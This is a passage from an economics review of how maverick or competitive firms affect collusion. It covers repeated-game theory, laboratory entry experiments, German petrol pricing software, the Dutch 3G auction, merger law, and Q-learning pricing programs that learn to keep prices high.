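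If the expected number of fixed firms is 100, the margin can be at most about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under joint monopoly, and industry profit can be at most 0.16, compared with 0.25. If the expected number is ten, profit can be as high as 0.23, so the limit hardly constrains a cartel. Lowering the maximum margin to 0.05 would take about 25,000 expected fixed firms. The asymptotic result is striking, but it offers little guidance for an industry with a few dozen producers.

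### When everyone knows who competes

The theorem also depends on uncertainty about the number of fixed players. Suppose everyone knows that exactly ten of 100 players always defect, and can count the defectors after each round. The other 90 can cooperate as long as they count ten, and all defect forever if they count eleven. Each of the 90 then earns 1.80 per round on average, compared with 1 if everyone defects, and with these payoffs a discount factor of 0.56 is enough to deter an eleventh defector. In this case Δ is 1, its highest possible value, and the theorem sets no limit. Cooperation may therefore be easier to sustain when ten players are known to compete than when the number could be ten or eleven.

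Anonymity also matters, because players who can recognise their partners can use a separate trigger strategy in each pair. Fixed players then prevent cooperation only in their own pairs. But as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge, each pair meets less often in a larger group, which weakens the threat of punishment. With the payoffs above, the discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.99 for 100 players and 0.999 for 1,000. Contagion requires much less patience in large groups, but it fails when there are fixed players.

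In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky drop anonymity, so players can reward or punish particular members of the group, but still assume that all players start in the same position. The question is then whether the group can hold a competitor's payoff below the average. They call an action population dominant if a player who takes it always earns more than the group's average, by at least some amount c times the fraction of the group that does something else. If fixed players take such an action and their number is uncertain in the same way as before, rational players in a large group almost always take it too.

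In the prisoner's dilemma with recognisable partners, no action is population dominant. The other players can defect against one member while cooperating among themselves, which leaves that member with a below-average payoff. Rational players can therefore cooperate if they are patient enough.

Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with a group whose members decide each period whether to work for the common benefit and can send each other money at a small transaction cost. Never working and never paying is population dominant in this group. Rewards for working do not get members to work, because someone has to pay for the rewards, and a rational player can copy the fixed players and avoid both the work and the payments. Compulsory fines would, because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average.

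A third example allows for cases in between. Players meet in pairs, and one who helps its partner loses C and gives the partner B, while every other member of the group gains X. Refusing to help is population dominant exactly when X is more than (B − C)/2. If C is 1 and B is 3, the threshold is 1. When X is below the threshold, the group can punish a member who refuses by withholding help from it alone, and patient players who see everyone's actions can cooperate. When X is above the threshold, a member who refuses gains so much from the help others give each other that its payoff stays above the average.

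Sellers in a single market are usually closer to the second of these situations. If three sellers in Lee's market sold at cost to punish a fourth that always charged 1.25, they would earn nothing, while the fourth would still earn about 0.03 per period. Firms that compete in many separate local markets might be better able to punish a competitive firm, because they could cut prices only where it sells.

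### A small chance of a cooperative partner

A little uncertainty about types can also have the opposite effect. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who know when their game will end. If it is certain that both are rational, neither ever cooperates. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for much of such a game.

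Suppose the second player thinks there is a small probability ε that the first can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. If a rational first player ever departs from tit-for-tat, the second learns that it is rational, and both then defect until the end. While many rounds remain, a rational first player therefore does better to follow tit-for-tat and keep the second cooperating. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper bound that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

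With the payoffs used above, their argument implies that if ε is 10%, a rational first player will copy tit-for-tat as long as more than 82 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players then cooperate for at least the first 900, provided they do not settle on an equilibrium when another would make at least one of them better off and neither worse off. The second player has reason to play along even if it has ruled out that the first is a tit-for-tat player, as long as the first is unsure whether the second has ruled this out.

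Rational players copy the unusual type in both models, but for different reasons. In the two-player game, they gain from copying tit-for-tat because it changes what the partner does, while in a large anonymous group, they gain from copying a defector because it changes almost nothing that the others do. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that even if some members of a large group play tit-for-tat, rational players would still almost always compete, as long as each player also has some independent chance of being a fixed competitor.

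## Laboratory markets with one rivalistic person

Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that some members of a group compete whatever the others do. Engel and Ockenfels looked for people who like competing and placed them, one at a time, in small laboratory markets. On average, these markets were no more competitive than markets without such a person. When the first two sellers had been colluding, a competitive newcomer lowered the price, but so did a newcomer who cared only about their own profit, and by just as much.

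### Who counts as rivalistic

A few days before the market experiment, each participant made 32 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In one choice, they could keep 397 units and give the partner 304, or give each person 354. Psychologists use such choices to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff, and express it as an angle. Someone who always takes the larger amount for themselves scores 0, someone who always splits equally scores 45, and a pure altruist scores 90. People with negative scores will give up money to get further ahead of their partner. At −45, they will give up one unit to widen the gap by one unit.

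Of the 88 people with a score, 12 were rivalistic, 27 were selfish and 49 had positive scores, which Engel and Ockenfels interpret as a dislike of being ahead. Eleven of the 12 rivalistic people were only mildly rivalistic. The nine most rivalistic people joined nine markets as newcomers, one in each. Another 22 markets each had a newcomer who was either one of eleven people with a score of exactly zero or one of the eleven with the highest scores.

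### A newcomer in a market of two

Two incumbents sold a product that cost nothing to make, at a price of 100 minus their total output. They played ten rounds while the future entrant watched the price and total output. The experimenters then surprised the incumbents by adding the entrant, and all three played ten more rounds. No participant knew anyone else's score, or that the scores had decided who entered which market.

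At the Nash equilibrium, two sellers make 33.3 units each and the price is 33.3. Three sellers make 25 each and the price is 25. The joint-monopoly price is 50 in both cases.

In theory, a rivalistic entrant should push the price below 25. In the model that Engel and Ockenfels use, an entrant that values a unit of lead over the incumbents as much as a unit of its own profit produces 33.3 units. Incumbents who understand its motives cut back to 22.2 each, which leaves the price at 22.2. The entrant earns 741 per round, more than the Nash profit of 625, because the incumbents produce less. Each incumbent earns 494.

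Sellers made an average of about 33 units each before entry and about 25 afterwards, regardless of which type of person entered. The rivalistic entrants even sold slightly less than the incumbents.

But the markets differed a great deal, and across all 31, sellers tended to produce more after entry where the incumbents had produced more before it. Engel and Ockenfels therefore ran a regression that let the effect of the entrant's type depend on how much the incumbents had produced before entry. Its coefficients imply the following prices.

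| Output per incumbent before entry | Price before entry | After: entrant dislikes being ahead | After: selfish entrant | After: rivalistic entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (joint monopoly) | 50 | 44.9 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| 33.3 (Nash) | 33.3 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 30.0 |

The paper's main finding is that, if the incumbents had colluded perfectly, a rivalistic entrant closes about 65% of the gap between the joint-monopoly price and the three-seller Nash price, while an entrant who dislikes being ahead closes about 20%. With the rivalistic entrant, buyers are better off and the average seller's profit is about a tenth lower. But the advantage of having a rivalistic entrant disappears once the incumbents' earlier output reaches about 31 units each, slightly less than the Nash quantity. For a selfish entrant, the limit is about 36 units.

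The 65% figure is close to the textbook result, in which one best-responding producer among three closes two-thirds of the gap if the other two keep their output at the joint-monopoly level. The match may be a coincidence, because the incumbents in the experiment did not hold their output fixed.

The last column of the table is harder to believe. It implies that the price ends up between 30 and 34 whatever happened before, and that a rivalistic entrant would raise the price in a fiercely competitive market. With only nine such markets, the exact numbers are not very reliable. The dependence on earlier output is statistically strong, but the paper reports it only after a simple comparison of averages found no effect, so it needs replication.

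Engel and Ockenfels attribute the pattern to what the entrants had seen. If a selfish entrant expects each incumbent to cut output by a quarter to make room, its best response is 31.3 units after perfect collusion, 25 after Nash play and 20 if the incumbents had been producing 40 each. An entrant who has seen high output therefore produces less. But their formula also predicts that a rivalistic entrant will produce more than a selfish one in all three cases (35.9, 31.3 and 27.5 units with the preferences above), whereas the table shows a higher price with a rivalistic entrant in every row. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that an entrant who dislikes being ahead competes less aggressively against colluding incumbents than the other two types do, but no clear sign that wanting to beat rivals makes an entrant more competitive than selfishness alone.

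### What the incumbents did

Engel and Ockenfels looked for such a sign by fitting a trend to each incumbent's output in the first ten rounds and extending it over the next ten. They reduced this forecast by a quarter to allow for the third seller. Incumbents facing a selfish entrant stayed close to the forecast, and those facing an entrant who disliked being ahead produced much more. Only those facing a rivalistic entrant produced less, by about 2.4 units each over the first nine rounds after entry.

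That difference is significant (p = 0.002), but it fades after the sixth round, and including the tenth round shrinks it to 1.6 units and makes it insignificant (p = 0.15). The forecasts were also unreliable, because many of the trends came from markets that had not settled. Only 17 of the 62 incumbents had kept their output constant over the last five rounds before entry.

If the effect is real, the incumbents responded to rivalistic entrants by producing less, as the theory of strategic substitutes predicts, and this kept the price higher than it would otherwise have been. In the regression behind the table, however, incumbents in formerly collusive markets also produced more when the entrant was rivalistic than when it disliked being ahead. The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because they use different benchmarks and the trend comparison pools collusive markets with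 competitive ones. But they leave it unclear whether one rivalistic person makes the others compete or merely takes some of their sales.

In the first round after entry, the entrant's type affected the entrant's own output but not the incumbents'. The incumbents did not know the scores, so they could only react to what the entrant produced. There is weak evidence (p = 0.09) that they cut their output after a round in which a rivalistic entrant had produced a lot. Incumbents whose outputs had been very similar before entry did not cut back significantly, which Engel and Ockenfels take as a sign that an established norm is harder to break.

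### Arriving and being there

A third seller joined every market in this experiment in round 11, and the treatments differed only in whether that person was rivalistic, selfish or generous. The Q-learning sellers' prices had fallen when they met any unfamiliar partner, so the effect of rivalry was hard to isolate. Here, the selfish and generous entrants were also unfamiliar, so comparing them with the rivalistic entrants separates the effect of rivalry from that of meeting someone new.

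No group had one of the chosen rivalistic entrants among its sellers from the first round, so the experiment cannot show how such a person affects a market when present from the start, including whether the other two sellers would ever learn to collude. Engel and Ockenfels studied entry because merger authorities mostly want to protect the competition that a newcomer has brought. However, a merger removes a firm that is already in the market, and removing a rivalistic seller may not simply undo the effect of its arrival, because the other two may have learned to compete in the meantime.

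After round 20, the incumbents had a chance to pay the entrant to stay out for ten more rounds. Each incumbent named the most it would pay, and the entrant named its price. The computer picked one of the two offers at random, and if it met the entrant's price, that incumbent alone paid. In the first version of their paper, from 2013, Engel and Ockenfels concluded that the incentive to buy out a rivalistic entrant was too weak. A single incumbent would gain less than the entrant would lose. At the Nash equilibrium, going from three sellers back to two raises an incumbent's profit by 486 per round, but the entrant would give up 625. With the rivalistic entrant described earlier, the figures are 617 and 741. The two incumbents together would gain enough to cover the entrant's loss, but the rules did not let them share the payment, so each would have been paying for a benefit that went equally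 to the other.

### One more seller, of any type

The third seller makes collusion less attractive relative to cheating, even if that seller is not especially competitive. In the two-seller market, each seller earns 139 more per round by colluding than by playing the Nash quantity, and the most profitable one-round departure from collusion gains 156. The gain from colluding is thus 89% of the gain from cheating. With three sellers, it is only 75%.

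In experiments with people, the number of sellers affects collusion. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier quantity experiments and ran their own with two to five sellers. They found some collusion with two sellers, output around the Nash level with three, and no collusion with four or five.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tested whether adding a seller hinders collusion because of the extra person or because the incentives change. They designed markets in which a seller's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, and set the payoffs so that the gain from colluding was 64% of the gain from cheating whether there were two, three or four sellers. Average output did not depend on the number of sellers in these markets, although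 it did in the standard market, as in the earlier work. An extra seller therefore seems to hinder collusion mainly by changing what the others can earn from colluding, whether or not the extra seller is rivalistic.

Since all the markets in the entry experiment went from two sellers to three, this effect cancels out when we compare types of entrant. It also helps us judge how much the type of entrant matters. Where the incumbents had been at the Nash level, an entrant who disliked being ahead still brought the price down from 33.3 to about 27, and the type of entrant made no reliable difference. Where the incumbents had colluded perfectly, the same kind of entrant lowered the price by only about 5, and a selfish or rivalistic one lowered it by about 11 more.

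Few entrants can have faced well-established collusion, because the incumbents had produced 33.6 units each on average, slightly more than the Nash quantity. Ten rounds may be too few for collusion to develop. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let people play for 1,200 periods and found, as an earlier experiment of that length had, that pairs slowly became more collusive. None of their four-seller markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Nash level throughout. An entrant who joined a pair after several hundred rounds would have faced much more collusion, from incumbents with much more practice at it.

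### A seller who always charged the minimum

The number of sellers matters even more in price competition. In *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000), each person chose a whole number from 2 to 100. Whoever chose the lowest number in a market earned that amount and the others earned nothing, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 2. Groups of 12 people played ten rounds against randomly drawn opponents. By the last round the average winning number was about 37 with two sellers per market, about 4 with three and about 2 with four.

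In one of the two-seller sessions, a participant acted as a pure competitor, choosing 2 in every round, but the others did not follow. In the last round, the average choice was almost 50 and the second lowest was 38. This is probably because participants were matched at random. Each of the other 11 people could expect to meet the competitor about once in ten rounds, and could still earn money with a high number in the remaining rounds. In a fixed pair, the competitor's partner could never have earned anything by choosing a higher number.

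The reverse happened in one of the four-seller sessions. A participant chose 100 in each of the first three rounds, apparently to invite the others to raise their prices, and by the fifth round six of the 12 participants were choosing 100. The average winning number rose from 6 in the first round to 28 in the sixth, but then people seemed to give up, and the average fell to 2.4 by the tenth. With four sellers in a market, a high price earns nothing unless all three rivals also price high, so a few participants choosing low numbers were enough to make the attempt fail.

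Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that occasional odd choices could explain why prices stay higher with two sellers than with four. Suppose every rival normally chooses 2 but has a 10% chance of choosing 50. A seller with one rival earns 4.9 on average by choosing 49, compared with 1.1 by choosing 2. With three rivals, 49 wins only if all three choose 50, which happens once in a thousand rounds. Choosing 49 then earns only 0.05 on average, while choosing 2 earns at least 0.5. A small chance that others are cooperative can therefore keep prices up with two sellers but not with four.

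### A price war that ended

People sometimes respond to one or two competitors by fighting back. In *Tacit Collusion in Auctions and Conditions for its Facilitation and Prevention*, Li and Plott (2009) built a "collusion incubator", in which eight bidders competed for eight items at once in auctions with rising prices. Every bidder knew the others' values, which followed a symmetrical pattern that made collusion easy. The first part of the experiment continued until the group colluded perfectly. The collusion matched the equilibrium that was best for the buyers, and it survived several changes to the auction rules that should have weakened it.

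One intervention did disrupt the collusion. The experimenters secretly changed the values of two items for two periods, which gave some participants a reason to bid for items that the tacit arrangement had left to others. According to Engel and Ockenfels, these participants started bidding for them, others retaliated and a price war broke out. After a while the group went back to colluding.

Li and Plott compare the resulting head-to-head competition to the effect of a maverick and call the change the only clearly successful remedy they tried. It set off a price war, but the group later returned to colluding. Because the change in values lasted only two periods, this provides little evidence about the effect of a permanent competitor. It does suggest that a group that has once found a collusive arrangement can find it again after a brief spell of aggressive bidding.

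The other bidders in the auction answered high bids with high bids, unlike the incumbents in the quantity experiment, who gave way to a rivalistic entrant if they reacted at all. This retaliation made the conflict much more costly for the bidders and better for the seller. The rising-price format makes retaliation easy because bidders can respond to each other before the sale closes. *Collusion Facilitating and Collusion Breaking Power of Simultaneous Ascending and Descending Price Auctions* (2009) reports that in the same kind of incubator, a switch to falling prices destroyed the collusion. In a falling-price auction, the first bidder to accept the current price gets the item, so the others have no time to respond.

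### Students and firms

In both experiments aggressive behaviour had a known cause. Li and Plott changed what some bidders stood to gain, and that carries over to firms fairly directly, because a firm's costs or orders can change without its rivals knowing. The personality scores of students in Bonn carry over less directly. Companies usually decide through several people, their managers often know the managers of rival firms, and the people who reach such positions are not a random sample. Engel and Ockenfels acknowledge this but reply that individuals still make the decisions in the end, that companies choose managers partly for their personalities and might pick an aggressive one on purpose, and that financial markets judge some firms by their performance relative to others.

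These are reasons to think that rivalistic firms exist, but the experiment cannot show how common they are. Few experiments use real managers. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite one, by Waichman and colleagues, in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three when they could not communicate, though the difference was not significant among managers. That result concerns the number of sellers, not whether managers are rivalistic.

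The result for selfish entrants may be more useful to firms because it doesn't depend on an unusual personality. A newcomer who only wanted to earn as much as possible, and who hadn't taken part in the incumbents' restraint, lowered a collusive price as much as a rivalistic newcomer did. Selfish people were also more than twice as common in the sample as rivalistic people.

A rivalistic firm would also have to stay in business. In theory, when firms choose quantities, it can earn more than the Nash profit if its rivals recognise its motives and produce less in response. The rivalistic entrants in the laboratory did not earn this extra profit. They sold less than the incumbents on average and earned less, so an owner who cared about profit would have had little reason to hire them.

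## Aggressive sellers in real markets and in merger law

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find markets that already differ in whether they have a competitive seller, and they rarely know how each firm sets its prices. German petrol stations provide unusually good data because they have had to report every price change in real time since August 2013. Websites and phone apps show drivers the prices, and rival stations can see them too.

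### One station without pricing software

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Its suppliers say that it learns from past prices and sales, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same main title. They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks came within four weeks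 of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers, who could raise margins even without it. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of any one station's circumstances.

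In the January 2021 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues found no significant change in margins at stations with no rival in their postcode. In markets with two stations, the average margin did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, if both did. The published version adds markets with three stations, where margins also rose only if all of them adopted. The size of the increase is less certain than the pattern, since Assad and colleagues estimated it at 28% in a 2020 version.

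Better demand forecasts should have helped stations without rivals too, so the software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition. Where both stations had adopted the software, margins began to rise only about a year later. Around the same time, each station became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

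These results fit the idea that one non-adopter is enough to protect competition, and response speed may explain why. Undercutting a rival is profitable only until the rival reacts, so neither station gains much from it when both react immediately. If only one station has the software, it can still take sales from its slower rival, so it has less reason to keep its price up. A non-adopter may therefore protect competition just by reacting slowly, even if it doesn't price aggressively.

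However, the non-adopters preserved the margin that stations had earned before, which may already have been above the Nash level. Germany introduced the reporting rule partly because regulators worried about tacit collusion. The study also follows stations as they adopt the software, not as they give it up, so it cannot show whether one competitive station would bring high margins back down.

Another possible explanation is that both stations bought software from the same supplier, which could then have used data from each to coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov cannot see which station uses which product, and they suggest that competition authorities carry out a census. If shared software is the cause, a station with a different product might protect competition as effectively as a station with no software, which would support proposals to keep pricing algorithms diverse.

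Prices could also have risen without collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that software that reacts automatically to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. In the earlier market with two different products, for example, a seller that knew its rival would always best-respond kept both prices slightly above the Nash level. This effect needs only one automated seller, yet German margins did not change when only one station adopted such software. However, the average margin in the example rises by only about 4%, which would be hard to detect.

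### Petrol prices in Canada

Eckert and West (2004), in *A tale of two cities*, used petrol prices that people had reported to websites to look for maverick retailers in two Canadian cities. They concluded that the prices were consistent with tacit collusion in Vancouver and with mavericks preventing it in Ottawa. According to Engel and Ockenfels, the study found that collusion would have been equally feasible in both cities, but prices varied much more in Ottawa, both between stations and over time.

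Prices that vary are not necessarily low. Over four weeks in the summer of 2003, the retail margin was 6.0 cents per litre in Ottawa and only 2.4 in Vancouver, the supposedly collusive city, according to Canada's Library of Parliament. Refiners earned more in Vancouver, so the combined refining and retail margins were close, at 17.8 cents in Ottawa and 18.3 in Vancouver. Four weeks of data prove little, because retail margins swing widely (Winnipeg's was negative at the time). Still, a comparison of two cities would be more convincing if it showed a lasting difference in margins as well as in how much prices moved.

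According to the Government of Canada, price wars are far more common in markets with many small independent firms. Yet Québec City's stations had many owners and earned high margins for years. *Understanding Price Wars* (2024) attributes these margins to the branded suppliers, which coordinated the stations' prices zone by zone. A price war in 2000 interrupted the coordination, which later resumed, much as bidders in the laboratory returned to colluding after their price war.

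Colluding firms can also make it worthwhile for a potential maverick to join them. Clark and Houde (2013), in *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers*, used court records of conversations between members of Canadian petrol cartels. The cartels used delays in price changes to give stronger firms a larger share of the market, since a firm that raises its price after the others picks up extra sales in the meantime. This resembles the unequal split that Ivaldi and colleagues described, and these firms could arrange it because they talked to each other.

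A single firm can also move a petrol market away from competition. Byrne and de Roos (2016), in *Learning to coordinate*, studied 15 years of prices in one metropolitan area and found that BP, the market leader, used a series of price experiments to steer the other stations into tacit collusion.

### A sixth bidder for five licences

In July 2000, the Dutch government auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks. The country already had five mobile operators, and no bidder could win more than one licence. *The Dutch UMTS-Auction* (van Damme, 2002) roughly calculates that a licence was worth about €5 billion to an incumbent with a third of the market, but only €0.5 billion to a newcomer.

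Newcomers therefore had little hope of winning, and most gave up before the auction began. T-Mobile partnered with the incumbent Ben, Hutchison withdrew after announcing possible cooperation with the incumbent KPN, and a third firm, NTL, pulled out 20 minutes before the start. That left the five incumbents and Versatel, a small company that was building a fibre network.

Without Versatel, the incumbents could have had their licences for almost nothing. The government believed the law required it to allocate every licence, so it had agreed to lower the minimum price to zero if nobody bid. With six bidders, one was always without a licence and had to outbid someone or leave.

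Two of the licences covered more spectrum than the other three. At first KPN, Libertel and Telfort bid the two large ones up to about 556 million guilders each, while the small ones stayed below one million. Telfort then switched to the small licences, which left four bidders competing for three, and those prices rose too. Versatel stayed in for 305 rounds. The winning bids totalled 5.9 billion guilders, about €2.7 billion.

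One extra bidder had far more effect here than the lone competitor did in the earlier first-price auction, but the incumbents may not have been colluding. Five competitive bidders for five similar licences would also have paid almost nothing, so Versatel's main effect was to make licences scarce. The Dutch competition authority later investigated talks between Versatel and Telfort and found no evidence that the talks were meant to influence competition in the auction or had influenced it.

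Versatel did not expect to win a licence either. The day before the auction, it said on its website that it did not want to "end up with nothing whilst other players get their licenses for free", and it invited the incumbents to negotiate over access to their networks. All five would have gained if Versatel had left, but a deal with one of them would have been enough, so each could leave the offer to the others. The incumbents in the laboratory faced the same problem when they could pay an entrant to stay out.

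On the afternoon of Friday 21 July, Telfort's lawyer sent Versatel a letter accusing it of bidding only to raise its rivals' costs or win concessions, and threatening to hold it liable for the damage. Versatel made its last bid later that day. When Telfort outbid it on Monday, Versatel stopped and the auction ended.

The total rose by 857 million guilders that Monday, although Versatel placed no bids. Its Friday bid still held one licence for most of the day, so the five incumbents were competing for the other four. Telfort could guess that Versatel had given up, but the other incumbents had no way of knowing and kept bidding against it for a few hours.

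The auction raised €170 per head, compared with €650 in the United Kingdom. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer (2001) argues that licences had similar values across Europe, and blames the low revenues on auction designs that made collusion easier or failed to attract entrants. With only one more bidder than licences, the price of the small licences could rise only to about what the weakest bidder was willing to pay. Versatel's last bid was about €390 million, somewhat below van Damme's estimate of what a licence was worth to a newcomer.

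### Mavericks in merger law

Competition authorities cannot order a firm to compete aggressively, but they can try to stop a rival from buying one that does. In their 1992 merger guidelines, the US agencies expressed concern about losing firms that are "unusually disruptive and competitive influences in the market", and they kept the idea in the 2010 version. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in 1964, when it ruled against the aluminium producer Alcoa's purchase of Rome Cable, arguing that Rome was an aggressive competitor.

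A draft of the 2023 guidelines would have let the agencies presume that a merger makes coordination more likely if it eliminates a maverick. The final version dropped that presumption, according to *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ*, a note by the law firm Cravath. The agencies can still conclude that losing a maverick makes coordination more likely. Both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines after the change of administration, according to *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, by the law firm Vedder. Brown (2026) reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the Federal Trade Commission was still using them in January 2026.

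The European Commission raises the same concern in its 2004 guidelines and gives the example of a firm that has not followed its rivals' price increases. On 30 April 2026, it published a draft that would replace these guidelines with a single framework for all types of merger. *A new era for EU Merger control?* (2026), an article by the news service GRIP, notes that the draft gives companies more room to argue that a merger would bring benefits of scale.

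The Commission applied this idea to T-Mobile Austria's purchase of tele.ring, another mobile operator. The merged company would not have been the largest in Austria, so market shares alone gave less reason to object. But the Commission found that for three years tele.ring had played "by far the most active role on the market" with its aggressive prices. It approved the purchase in 2006 only after the companies agreed to sell major tele.ring assets to an independent competitor.

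Such a purchase could end the price-cutting even if nobody colludes. Suppose an operator earns €10 a month from each customer and could win 100,000 new customers by cutting its price by €1. They would bring in €900,000 a month, but the operator would lose €1 a month on every existing customer. With 500,000 existing customers, it would gain €400,000 a month from the cut, but with two million it would lose €1.1 million. If the larger operator buys the smaller one, it has 2.5 million customers and even less reason to cut. The Commission likewise objected to the loss of tele.ring's own competition, and did not need to find that the remaining operators would collude.

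On this reasoning, selling the assets was a sensible remedy, because a buyer with few customers of its own would also have reason to cut prices. The remedy would make less sense if tele.ring had competed hard because its managers enjoyed beating their rivals, since the buyer would not get those managers along with the assets.

A maverick outside the merger can also help the merging firms' case. Engel and Ockenfels cite the Commission's 2008 decision on the insurers Euler Hermes and OeKB, whose merger gave them between 45% and 55% of an Austrian market for credit insurance. The Commission was not concerned, partly because a new entrant, Atradius, had become a maverick. Relying on a smaller firm to restrain a company with about half the market is reasonable only if the smaller firm can expand.

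### The dispute over the concept

Critics object that authorities have no good explanation of why mavericks exist. Fruits (2020) argues in *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* that if all firms have the same costs and demand, they are all equally tempted to undercut, so nothing explains why one of them should be the maverick; and that if the model simply assumes one firm is different, its conclusion follows from that assumption. Engel and Ockenfels add that lower costs or more capacity would explain aggressive prices but would also tend to make a firm large, whereas authorities often describe mavericks as small.

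In a 2002 article, *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, the legal scholar and economist Jonathan Baker argued that because firms in real markets differ, one of them usually has less to gain than the others from a higher collusive price. The others cannot raise the price beyond the point at which that firm would break away. Baker calls this firm the maverick, even though it may be colluding too.

The earlier market with two different products can illustrate his argument. Suppose both sellers charge the same price and use trigger strategies. A seller with discount factor δ will then go along with a price of at most

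4 + 24δ/(9 − δ)

or the joint-monopoly price of 5.50, whichever is lower. A seller with a δ of 0.9 would accept 5.50, but one with a δ of 0.3 will not go above 4.83, so they cannot sustain a common price above 4.83. If a more patient owner buys the second seller and its δ rises to 0.4, the limit rises to 5.12. Making the first seller more patient has no effect. In Baker's theory, then, a maverick limits how far collusion can raise the price, but need not bring the price down to the Nash level.

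Baker also suggested that an authority could identify a maverick by evidence that the firm had refused to follow its rivals' price increases, or that an event affecting only that firm had moved prices across the market. Without such evidence, the authority can look at features such as spare capacity. Evidence of past conduct answers Fruits's objection better than a list of features does, because it doesn't depend on assuming which firm is different. But a firm could stop being a maverick when its situation changes, even without a merger. Engel and Ockenfels mention, for example, that a firm in financial distress may care less about future profits, and that an entrant may have to price aggressively when customers find it costly to switch.

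Engel and Ockenfels suggest that some decision makers like to be ahead, though their laboratory test gave this only limited support. Donja Darai, Catherine Roux and Frédéric Schneider studied what happens to sellers who charge low prices when firms can merge. As Fruits describes their experiment, four people sold an identical product that cost nothing to make, and whoever charged the lowest price served the whole market. After every ten periods, each seller could offer to merge with another. Sellers with low prices received more offers and were more reluctant to accept them. The experimenters concluded that firms may use mergers to eliminate mavericks when collusion has failed.

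Fruits replies that the low-priced sellers may have thought they had a special skill, or may not have understood the game. Merging was clearly the most profitable choice, because the buyer paid nothing and the acquired seller received an equal share of later profits. About 80% of the experiments ended in monopoly, so even the reluctant sellers usually merged eventually. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment explains why a seller becomes a maverick. But if rivals can usually acquire the seller that keeps prices low, authorities have reason to examine such mergers, whatever made that seller aggressive.

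## Q-learning sellers facing rivals that learn differently

In a simulated market where software sets the prices, researchers know exactly how each seller decides and can replace one seller's program while leaving the other's alone. Most of these studies start with two copies of the same Q-learning program, which settle on high prices together. When a more competitive program replaces one copy, prices usually fall but tend to stay well above the Nash level.

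### How a Q-learning seller learns

The standard experiment comes from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Its market is effectively a two-seller version of Lee's, with a Nash price of 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the joint-monopoly price.

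The program's state, s, is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, so there are 225 possible states. For each state and each price p, the program stores an estimate, Q(s, p), of what it will earn by charging p now and the best price in each later period, with later profits discounted. These estimates form a table of 3,375 numbers. Each period, the program does the following.

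1. It finds the row of the table for last period's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit, π, and the new pair of prices, s′.
4. It updates the estimate for the price it has just tried:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

The maximum is the highest estimate in the new state's row. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor. In a typical run, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

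Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last period. Each earned 0.337, and earning that forever would be worth 0.337/0.05, or 6.74. The most profitable undercut, to about 1.66, earns 0.412 at once. Suppose the program overestimates the value of undercutting at 6.80, and the state that follows is worth only 6.40 because the rival tends to cut its price too. After one undercut, the estimate falls to 0.85 × 6.80 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.40), or 6.75. After a second, it falls to 6.71, below 6.74, so the program goes back to the high price, having learned to avoid a price war without being instructed to.

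At first, the program picks every price at random. The share of prices picked at random then falls to 37% after 100,000 periods and to less than 1% after 500,000. Han (2021) reports in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* that pairs of these programs take about 850,000 periods to settle. With one price change an hour, that would take 97 years. Werner (2025) therefore argues in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* that firms would train such programs in a simulation and stop the learning before using them.

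Calvano and colleagues found that the settled pairs typically had a collusion index of about 0.7 and charged about 1.78. The pairs also responded to a forced price cut with the temporary retaliation described earlier. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso questioned whether that retaliation keeps prices high, but the high prices are easy to reproduce.

### One competitive program in the same market

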